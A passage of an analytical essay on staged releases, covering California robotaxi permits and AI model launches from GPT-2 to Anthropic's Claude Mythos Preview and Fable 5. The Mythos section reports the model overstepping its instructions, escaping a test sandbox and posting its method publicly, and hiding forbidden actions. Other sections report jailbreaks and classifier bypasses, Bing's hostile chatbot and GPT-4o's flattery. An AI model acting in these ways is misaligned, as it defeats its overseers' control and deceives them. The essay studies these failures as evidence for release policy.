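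The suspension did not affect Waymo. In March 2024 the CPUC allowed it to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula, despite objections from local officials. Treating Waymo separately was fair because it had a different car and a different record, although Waymo supplied most of the evidence about its own safety.

### Who supplies the data

Under the older rules, the DMV received less information as the risk to the public grew. A summary by SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, shows that companies with testing permits had to report every crash and every "disengagement", when a car leaves self-driving mode. Companies with commercial deployment permits did not have to report either to the DMV, though they sent crash reports to the federal road safety regulator and quarterly data to the CPUC.

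The 2026 rules largely close this gap. Companies with deployed cars must send the DMV their crash reports and quarterly figures on mileage and on cars that became immobilised in traffic. The DMV has also replaced disengagement reports with reports on system failures, a change described in Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. Disengagements were a poor measure of safety because a company could reduce them by choosing easy roads or telling its drivers to intervene less.

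Most of this information still comes from the companies. They sign their applications under penalty of perjury, and the DMV can suspend a permit over misleading information. These penalties are a strong deterrent only if misleading information is likely to be discovered, so it is important that the DMV can now get some evidence from other sources. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV can also demand video and an explanation after a credible report from a local agency or a member of the public.

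Outsiders can see that something has gone wrong, but they often need the company's records to find out how often or why. Tesla (2026), a competitor of Waymo, reminded the CPUC that a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 had stopped Waymo's cars. Anyone on the street could see the stopped cars, but at a hearing in January Waymo claimed confidentiality over its data on the stoppages. It also told the commission that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help from remote staff. That may well be true, but it leaves Waymo best placed to decide how to count its own failures.

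### Waymo's expansion and its crash record

Waymo moved through the permits more slowly than Cruise. It began charging for rides with a safety driver in February 2022 and received its driverless pilot permit that November, but it could not charge for driverless rides until the August 2023 vote. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after a long period of offering them only to employees.

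Waymo's evidence on safety is much stronger than Cruise's was. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had extended the analysis to more than 270 million miles and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes.

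Waymo's own staff did this work, chose the human benchmark and reported the crashes. But federal rules require the crash reports, and Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation. In a joint study, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo used insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, they found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Swiss Re was not fully independent either, but an insurer has its own reasons to estimate such risks correctly. An error large enough to erase the whole difference seems unlikely.

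The 2025 comparison covered only surface streets, so it was weak evidence about freeways, where cars travel faster and meet different hazards.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November. The agency said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

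Waymo replied that the construction closure incident involved no injuries or collision. It said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service, and it also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had already halted Waymo's freeway rides in the state once that year.

Waymo's reply is accurate, but its crash comparisons miss dangerous driving that injures no one. Three cars can drive into a work zone without adding to the injury figures, so the company could have an excellent crash rate until the day a car hit a road worker. The DMV did not have to wait for an injury before acting. The January 2026 draft of its testing rules, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe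 injury if the cars keep running until an investigation is finished.

The order is narrower than the one against Cruise. Waymo can continue on city streets, where it has far more evidence of safety. But *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that the order covers driverless testing as well as deployment, so Waymo can't relabel its freeway rides as tests. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must send the DMV data showing that it has fixed the problem. Crash rates would be of little use for this. Tests with staged construction closures on a track, followed by freeway driving with a safety driver, would be much more informative.

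### Tesla's beta

In October 2020 Tesla began sending software called Full Self-Driving Beta to selected customers. It could steer, brake and turn on city streets, but the customer had to watch the road and be ready to take over. From 2021 Tesla chose many of the new users by a "safety score", which it calculated from how they braked, turned and followed other cars. This was a kind of stage gate, but it tested the customers' driving rather than the software's. In November 2022 Tesla opened the beta to everyone in North America who had bought the software, which by then cost $15,000.

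These Tesla customers did much the same job as the test drivers at Waymo and Cruise, supervising unfinished software on public roads and correcting its mistakes. California requires a company testing a driverless car to use an employee, contractor or other designated person as the test driver, and to certify that the driver is competent. It also bars the company from charging the public for rides. These rules did not apply to Tesla's customers, because the DMV excludes driver-assistance systems that cannot drive without constant human attention.

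Tesla relied on that exclusion. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, it wrote that its software was not autonomous and that the driver remained responsible. It expected the same to be true of the finished city-streets feature. In January 2021, however, its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors he was highly confident that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, have argued that what a maker is trying to build should determine whether it needs a testing permit. California treats a Waymo with a safety driver as a test, even though someone is watching the road, because Waymo intends to remove that person. Tesla's position has some merit. Many carmakers sell driver assistance without a testing permit, and it would be odd to regulate two identical systems differently because one chief executive was more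 ambitious. But Tesla was selling its system under the name Full Self-Driving, and an untrained customer who believes the name may supervise it less carefully than a professional would.

Other road users had no say in this. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with the beta, after the federal road safety regulator found that the software could make the cars roll through stop signs or go straight from a turn-only lane. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis but corrected the software with an online update.

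Musk had explained the word "beta" in 2016, when Tesla used it for Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system. He wrote that Tesla tested every release extensively in-house first and used the label to make drivers less complacent. He said Tesla would remove it once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average American car. By early 2024, Autopilot had roughly reached that level according to Tesla's own figures, but those figures compared miles driven largely on highways with a national average for all roads.

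That spring Tesla renamed the newer software Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which described the driver's role more accurately but did not change the legal position. In July 2025 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, with its own employees supervising the software. Because the law treated these as ordinary cars with human drivers, Tesla could charge fares without going through the permit stages for driverless cars. A month later the CPUC opened a new proceeding on driverless passenger services and included driver-assistance systems in its scope (CPUC, 2025).

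## Early staged releases: GPT-2, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Tesla widened its beta by admitting more customers. OpenAI had already tried another approach in 2019, when it published small versions of GPT-2, a text-writing model, before the larger ones. In 2022 it opened ChatGPT to the public as a "research preview", and in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental".

### Four sizes of GPT-2

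GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, often in fluent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold the full model because people could use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. OpenAI instead published a much smaller version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1.5 billion in the full model.

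OpenAI called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. It did not announce a series of stages, and may not have had one in mind yet. MIT Technology Review reported that the company adopted the term "staged release" in May, three months after the first release.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
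| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. Cornell was one of four outside groups that OpenAI gave early access to the larger models. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use GPT-2, the University of Oregon studied GPT-2's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect the model's writing after someone had fine-tuned it.

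*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan to use findings from the smaller models in deciding what to do with the larger ones. Between releases, OpenAI's staff watched public forums for signs of misuse, tested the model for bias and built software to detect its writing. They also hoped the delay would give people time to become more sceptical of what they read.

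The Cornell team found that readers often noticed inaccuracies in GPT-2's news stories but explained them away because the stories seemed plausible. The Middlebury team trained the model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced propaganda broadly consistent with each ideology.

The partners were only partly independent, since OpenAI chose them and several co-authored its report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering finding.

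### Whether a finding could have stopped GPT-2

In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that it planned to publish the full GPT-2 model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. It did not specify which findings or how much misuse would change it.

OpenAI continued releasing larger versions of GPT-2 even though some of the evidence was unfavourable. In the post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, it wrote that research on how convincing machine-generated text was had made it more cautious about releasing language models, and it estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. When it released the full model in November, its own detector was about 95 per cent accurate.

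That gap makes a large difference when people write most of the posts. Suppose a website receives 100,000 posts a day, of which GPT-2 wrote 1,000. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of post would catch 950 of the machine-written ones and wrongly flag 4,950 written by people. At 99.9 per cent, it would catch 999 and wrongly flag 99. OpenAI acknowledged that its detector was not good enough to use alone and recommended combining it with human judgement and data about the accounts that posted the text.

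In the Cornell survey, the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI wrote that this made it "more inclined to release" the full one. Comparing the two models was a sensible way to judge the last step, but it would be a poor rule for a whole series of releases. If a company compares each model only with the one before and makes the steps small enough, every step will look safe, even if the last model is far more dangerous than the first.

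The best argument for releasing the full model was that other people were building similar ones. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models, so withholding the full version would have achieved little. OpenAI also said it was sticking to its plan to give the field a "test case of a full staged release process", which was a reason to complete the release regardless of what its partners found.

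A large spam campaign using the August version would probably have delayed the last release. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but it looked mainly at public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. Nothing the four partners could have found in the remaining three months seems likely to have stopped the last release.

Many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and Fortune (2025) reports that some suspected a publicity stunt. The academics were probably right that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but OpenAI knew less in February than in November. Waiting nine months as a precaution did fairly little harm, though it inconvenienced researchers who couldn't afford to train such a model themselves.

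### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company called it a free research preview and said it wanted to get users' feedback and learn about the product's strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). In the announcement, OpenAI did not set an end date, describe a next stage or say what would make it withdraw the product. Almost any result would have counted as a success because the aim was so general.

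In its announcement, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT could give plausible but wrong answers, show bias and sometimes comply with harmful requests. It had used people's ratings of the model's replies to train it, and had added a filter for unsafe content that it expected to miss some cases. OpenAI wrote that such training had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful output, but the announcement contained no test results and named no outside evaluators. The company had published far more evidence about GPT-2, although that model was much weaker.

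A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. On 1 February OpenAI announced a subscription for $20 a month, and on 1 March it began selling the underlying model to businesses to build into their own products. In May the free version still had the words "Free Research Preview" at the bottom of the page.

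ChatGPT was a deployment from its first day, because people used it for real homework and work. OpenAI called it a "research preview", which became hard to defend when the company started charging in February 2023. Until then, OpenAI could at least claim that it was still finding out what it had made. The label was a useful reminder that answers might be wrong, but a plain warning would have done that without suggesting that OpenAI had yet to decide whether to offer the product.

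OpenAI learned a great deal from the preview. Users quickly found ways to talk the chatbot out of its restrictions, and the company updated it repeatedly. As with the Met's changes to its cameras between trials, the updates helped improve the system, but nobody had said what evidence would be used to decide whether to expand it.

### GPT-4 and the Bing test in India

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited set of users in February 2023. Five weeks later, Microsoft confirmed that the preview had been running on GPT-4, which OpenAI had just announced (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI published its account of GPT-4's risks and safety tests with the announcement, so Bing's users had been using the model for weeks before they could read about its risks or know which model it was.

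In 2021, the two companies set up the procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board, a stage gate for such releases. According to Microsoft, the board would review a model before its first release if the model reached agreed levels of capability.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2024 New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald that he had been told Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to prevent a wider release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, adds that Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not tell OpenAI's board of directors about the test.

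Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. But Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft later confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If so, Shaw's denial was wrong on the main point, and the companies' stage gate failed in its first important case.

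Test users had noticed problems, and Semafor found their complaints from 2022 on a Microsoft forum. The chatbot had told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another wrote that Microsoft should remove it or fix it completely. A customer service representative replied that she wasn't sure she understood the post. It isn't certain which model these users had used, because Microsoft had been testing chat features in India since late 2020.

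In February 2023 the preview chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, said such behaviour was "impossible to discover in the lab", according to Fortune (2023). But Microsoft had already tested a chatbot outside the lab, and its users had reported similar behaviour. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, first said there had been no negative feedback of this type, then admitted his team had missed some cases.

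Microsoft may have had a second warning before the launch. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft about inaccurate or bizarre answers. Soon after Roose's article, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions, which it could have done at the start of the preview.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's experimental label

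Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and called it "experimental". Developers and paying subscribers got it first. Within a week, Google had begun offering it to free users of its Gemini app.

Google did not publish a model card, its name for a short system card, when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for the Gemini models, said that experimental releases were a way to collect feedback before a full launch. She said Google had tested the model's safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, three weeks after the launch, and more detail at the end of the month. The model became generally available in June.

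In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had accepted at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Signatories had promised to be open about how they assess risks and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, play. The parliamentarians argued that calling a publicly available model experimental did not exempt Google from these promises. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked the model.

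It is debatable whether Google broke the letter of the commitments, which set no deadline for publishing a model card. But its explanation for the delay was weak. If Google was still learning how the model behaved, users needed a list of known risks even more, and Google could have published the results it already had and added to them later. Waiting for general availability would have made sense if only a few selected testers had the model, but Google was offering it to the public by the end of the first week.

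Google later changed its practice. It released Gemini 3 Pro as a "preview" in November 2025, but this time published the model card at launch. In October 2026 it described its safety work on Gemini 4 Argon and disclosed a training error that had made a model more likely to take shortcuts without mentioning them. By then, new laws required some public reporting.

### The argument for iterative deployment

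OpenAI releases a series of increasingly capable models and learns from each, a practice it calls "iterative deployment". It argues that some harms appear only when people use a model for their own purposes. A company's testers can't predict everything that millions of users will try, or how a lonely person will respond to a chatbot after three months of daily conversation. Society also needs time to adapt. Teachers can't redesign their exams for a technology they have never seen, and legislators can't write good rules for it. If developers kept their models secret until they were satisfied with them, the public would eventually face a much more powerful system without any experience of weaker ones.

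If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000, fifty testers who each hold 100 conversations have only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing one. If 50,000 people hold ten conversations each, the chance that at least one of them sees a dangerous answer is above 99 per cent.

The same calculation weakens the case for releasing a model to everyone at once. The preview with 50,000 people would produce about five dangerous answers. A release to 100 million people, with ten conversations each, would produce about 10,000, and the developer would learn little more about that fault. OpenAI could have learned a lot about ChatGPT from a capped preview. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 was closer to such a preview.

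Small previews miss some things. Widespread cheating with AI, for example, becomes visible only when most pupils in a class can use it, and a society can't adapt to a product that only 50,000 people have. These are good reasons to release a model widely if its worst faults are tolerable. The case for wide release is much weaker if the model could help someone cause a disaster, because the harm from a single failure may outweigh anything people could learn from it.

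OpenAI has described its history in different ways. In 2025 it cited GPT-2 as an example of an older approach, in which it treated models with more caution than their abilities seemed to justify. Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, who worked on the release, accused the company of rewriting that history. In his view, the 2019 release was already iterative deployment. His account fits the events better, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and published what it learned at each one.

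A company learns nothing from even a wide release unless somebody looks at the results. Users in India found a serious fault in Microsoft's chatbot and described it in writing, but the people preparing the wider launch didn't know. The test exposed those users to a hostile chatbot with almost no benefit to Microsoft.

The company also has to study the right results. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then had, and made it excessively flattering. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* describes it encouraging people who appeared to be having psychotic episodes. Many users liked the new version. OpenAI later disclosed that it had first tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to approve, but that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway and withdrew it within days. The small first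 stage produced a favourable result because OpenAI was measuring whether people enjoyed the answers, which is a bad way to detect flattery.

Substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Irene Solaiman, who led the work on GPT-2's release. OpenAI left about three months between versions of GPT-2. Google began giving Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users after less than a week.

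### What a developer can take back

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled, and people used it through a website or an app. A company that offers a model this way can read conversations for signs of misuse, subject to its privacy rules. It can also block an abusive customer, add a filter or switch the model off.

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run the model on their own computer, so it could not recall any of the four versions or see what people did with them. Unlike with ChatGPT, all the useful caution had to come before each release. That makes the lack of a written condition for the last stage more serious. A developer that intends to publish the weights of a more dangerous model should first decide what evidence would make it keep them private permanently.

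A developer can also lose control of a staged release through a leak. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through an interface before publishing the weights. Solaiman reports that someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release began, ending the first stage before the company had chosen to. A plan that relies on being able to withdraw a model has to include protecting its weights.

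Published weights, such as GPT-2's, make outside evaluation easier. Researchers can study the model without the developer's permission, and nobody can cut off their access after a critical paper. They can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Outside evaluators of ChatGPT depend on OpenAI for access, and the company may change the hosted model at any time.

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it, but customers may make that difficult. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had become attached to the older model and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Withdrawing a model quickly limits further harm if the company notices the problem early enough, but it can't undo what has already happened, such as advice that someone has followed or spam that has reached its readers.

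## Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Nine weeks later Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

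### What the model could do

Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and write exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack a program) with little human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

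Outside groups also tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that an early version completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The network had no active defences, so the result is weak evidence about how the model would perform against well-protected companies. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found that the model had stronger cyber capabilities than earlier models, at a time when such capabilities were already improving fast.

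The model can find flaws in browsers, which helps developers fix them but also helps criminals attack people who haven't updated their browser. Anthropic withheld the model mainly for this reason. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to do so. The policy covers dangers such as biological weapons and AI systems that act against their developers, and Anthropic judged that those risks remained low. The decision was therefore at the company's discretion, and the policy contained no condition for reversing it.

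### Six weeks of internal use

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Staff could use previous models as soon as tests during training looked satisfactory. Anthropic worried that this one might damage the company's internal systems, so it added a 24-hour review during which only a small group could use the model. Specialists ran about a dozen kinds of test, such as replaying a week of staff requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no sign that it was pursuing goals of its own, and research leaders approved wider use.

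The review missed the worst problems. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. In one test, the model was asked to break out of a restricted computer and send a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. In rare cases, the model took a forbidden step and tried to hide it.

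Anthropic later explained why the review had missed this behaviour. The most worrying incidents happened during long tasks on networked computers, which the tests imitated poorly. They were also rare. The company's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding tool. At that rate, a test of 100,000 sessions would have less than a one in ten chance of including a case.

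IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important detail that others had overlooked. The review was a stage gate, because wider internal use could not begin until research leaders had seen the results. But Anthropic chose the questions, ran the tests and judged the answers itself, and did so very quickly. The monitoring that followed was more useful, because it led the company to change the model's training several times. Anthropic found no severe incidents of this kind with the final version. Some outside pilot users had already received earlier versions, although Anthropic heard of no serious incidents from them.

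### Who received it and on what terms

The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic restricted them to cybersecurity work and offered up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay. Its software monitored their requests for misuse but did not block suspicious ones, because that would have hindered legitimate security work. The company promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

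Amazon was both a partner and a distributor. On the same day, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that its cloud service would carry the model. By early June the programme had grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

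### What the restricted stage was for

Anthropic presented Glasswing mainly as a head start for defenders before other companies built similar models. It also planned to use its findings about Mythos Preview when releasing later models and designing their safeguards. The head start should last until defenders have fixed the most dangerous flaws or attackers have a comparable model anyway, while evidence-gathering on safeguards should continue until they have withstood determined attacks.

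The partners could show how useful the model was for defence but much less about misuse, because a bank's security engineers have no reason to trick the model into attacking a hospital. Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards first on a less dangerous model from its Opus series. That was sensible, but the preview alone could not then show whether a general release would be safe. The company also did not say how many flaws defenders had to fix or how long their head start should last.

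### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. People checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. About 91 per cent were genuine, and 62 per cent were both genuine and serious.

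Flaws took much longer to fix than to find. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14 per cent. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic thought it had probably missed some fixes that nobody had announced. But some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. The preview had created a lot of extra work for them, whether or not they could use the model themselves.

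When the project was almost five months old, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger and counted 202 fixed flaws and another 2,096 that Anthropic had reported but not confirmed as fixed (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic's findings totaled 26,153.

Maintainers had therefore fixed 0.8 per cent of all findings, but about 9 per cent of those they had either fixed or still had to deal with. The lower figure is a poor measure of how maintainers were coping, because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the findings. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, more than twice as many as its ledger, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. He also found that the model overrated severity. Of the flaws that both the model and maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent as serious or critical,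 while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

The ledger appears to leave out what partners fixed in their own software, so it understates the programme's benefit. But it shows about ten reported flaws still open for every one fixed, so a few more months of restriction probably would not have cleared the open-source backlog.

### Epoch AI's review of the leap

The research group Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic before the launch. In June it reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, though the 90 per cent range was wide, at 3 to 13 months.

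The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview gave them five findings, only one of which was a vulnerability, and it was minor.

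Anthropic could have measured the difference by giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and the same budget, then having people check the results without knowing which model had found each flaw. This would have been much easier to arrange than a control area for the cameras in Croydon. Epoch AI thought the new model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. That would still save maintainers time, although Garrity's figures on severity give some reason for doubt.

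### The step to Fable 5

Anthropic's published condition for general release was vague. In April it said it first had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

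Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed its position. The change may have been innocent, since Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch and may still have been testing them on 22 May. But it had not said how many hours of attack the safeguards had to survive, what kind of failure would delay the release, or who would decide. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the safeguards had passed a test set in advance or Anthropic had simply become more confident in them.

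Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available. It released a newer model in two forms, which it describes as two configurations of the same system.

| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| Users | Glasswing partners | Glasswing partners | Any customer |
| Risky cybersecurity requests | Monitored, not blocked | Cybersecurity safeguards lifted | Sent to Claude Opus 4.8 |
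| Price per million tokens, input / output | $25 / $125 after free credits | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 |

(Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flags one, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch this also applied to most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic knew that the classifiers would catch many harmless requests, but accepted this to release the model sooner. It estimated that the classifiers would affect fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks.

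Anthropic's main evidence came from attempts to jailbreak the model, or get round its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, while a narrow one unlocks only a particular behaviour. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in return for rewards and found none. Another outside tester sent single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

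AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. This weakens the other results because it suggests that a skilled team with more time might succeed. Anthropic disclosed this progress and released the model anyway. It argued that nobody can rule out such attacks, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. That is a reasonable standard for a product that attackers will test every day, but it is lower than reliably blocking misuse.

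### The export controls of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to shut off both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

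Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

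*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though other researchers with the report could repeat the comparison. The company also said it had designed its classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that a small bypass would reach only harmless behaviour. On this account, Amazon's researchers had got past the outer margin of the safeguards without reaching the dangerous abilities.

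Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The company said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers regain access to the restricted model, Mythos 5, but did not mention any change for Fable 5 in its letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised designated government agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that the agencies could test both before a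 broad release.

Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but objected that this order had not come from a clear, fair process set out in law. The objection is reasonable, because a company can't prepare for a standard that nobody has published. But Anthropic had not published a measurable standard for its own decision to release Fable 5 either.

It has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak's rating would depend on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A developer could turn such a scale into a stage gate by promising not to release a model with a known jailbreak above a certain score.

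### The case for restriction

*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), discusses Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. The number of serious flaws that partners found in the first weeks supports that argument, because attackers with the same model could have looked for them too. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi contrasts the decision with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, which rested on a general worry about what machine-written text might do. Anthropic, by contrast, could point to specific flaws in specific programs.

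Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) argued that the danger was smaller than feared, but it also quoted someone who said the model needed less detailed instructions than earlier ones, which makes hacking easier for less skilled people. Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests and that its release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI replied that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests too easy to separate the two models. It concluded that if Mythos-level abilities became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster.

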